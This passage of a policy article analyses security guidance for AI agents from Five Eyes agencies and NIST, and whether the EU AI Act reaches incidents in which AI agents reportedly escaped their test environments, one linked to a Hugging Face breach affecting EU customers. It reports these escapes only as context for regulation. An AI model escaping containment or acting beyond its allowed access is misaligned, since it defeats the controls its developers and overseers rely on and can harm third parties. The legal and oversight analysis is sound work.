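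### Too restrictive or too general?

Mayer Brown advises organizations to weigh the recommendations against other business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. This suggests that following all of them may be too burdensome for some organizations.

According to the introduction, organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out an assistant that reads confidential email and a coding agent with access to production systems. But the document also includes advice on agents that can reset systems or delete critical records. The conclusion supports a less restrictive reading, in which organizations start with low-risk tasks and, as they gain experience, give agents more autonomy.

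The guidance is also too general to settle many practical decisions. The agencies do not define a low-risk task or rank their recommendations by importance, so a small company that can afford only a few of the measures gets little help choosing among them.

The agencies also don't measure how much any recommendation reduces risk. Their main scenarios are hypothetical, and they write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". An organization could therefore follow every recommendation and still not know how safe its agent is. The same gaps weaken the agencies' advice to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should get more autonomy.

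Such general advice at least applies to many products and may take longer to go out of date. But the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that build or use agents in their work, not for laboratories that test hacking ability with the usual safeguards turned off. The Australian guidance from November on testing environments covers such tests more directly.

### American standards

The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to several publications from NIST, the US standards agency. One describes zero trust, an approach in which a system checks each request for access, including requests from inside its own network.

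In August 2025, NIST also proposed a set of control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls to a particular use. For example, the catalog requires least privilege, and an overlay can add guidance on applying it to an agent that chooses its own tools or passes work to another agent.

In January 2026 CAISI, which is part of NIST, asked the public for information on how to secure agents. It asked about injected instructions, compromised models and agents that cause harm without an attacker, and about ways to measure security and restrict an agent's access. In February NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

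These efforts do not create legal duties for private companies. The overlays could matter more to federal agencies, which already must choose their security controls from NIST's catalog.

In October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to an Axios report.

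### The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

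The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took a similar position in April, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026).

In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

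The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

Stanciuc says the formal investigations that Bloomberg reported on December 4 could open this month or slip to January. If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. So far it has announced no finding against either company.

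### Whether the research exemption covers internal tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption clearly covers the summer's incidents. He says lawmakers did not foresee agents escaping from tests, and an agent that escapes during development has hardly been "put into service".

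A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, which Bot Mutiny summarizes. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares a model's escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. It also reports that the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

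Under the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but not against a dangerous test that happened to harm nobody. If two companies left the same connection open, only the one whose model reached a European target would face enforcement. The Act would give developers a reason to isolate their tests, but no regulator could check that isolation beforehand.

Another question is when testing ends, because AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), published before the incidents, argues that internal use can bring a model under the Act. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, inside or outside the company.

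Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Apollo considers this exemption narrow because it does not extend to research aimed at a product. A model built only to study how a fruit fly moves might qualify, but one that helps a company develop its next product probably would not.

Apollo acknowledges that whether the Act applies to internal use is an open question. Its argument matters for the Hugging Face case because, as Andrš points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that OpenAI had kept in-house. Apollo's reading could bring that model under the Act if OpenAI was already using it for its own business in the EU, but would exempt it if it was still only in testing.

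The exemption also looks weaker for any model that was already on the EU market at the time of the test, since Article 2(8) covers only work done before a model is placed on the market. The Commission would need to establish which of the models involved were already on the market. It may also have a case even if the escape does not count as a release. Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although legal experts have questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

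Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by explicitly mentioning internal use in the law. Apollo Research cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

Victims of an escaped agent may also want compensation, which a fine does not provide. The EU proposed a directive on liability for harm from AI but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an October discussion with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, covers the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI system. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Anthropic ran the models and an outside partner built the environments.
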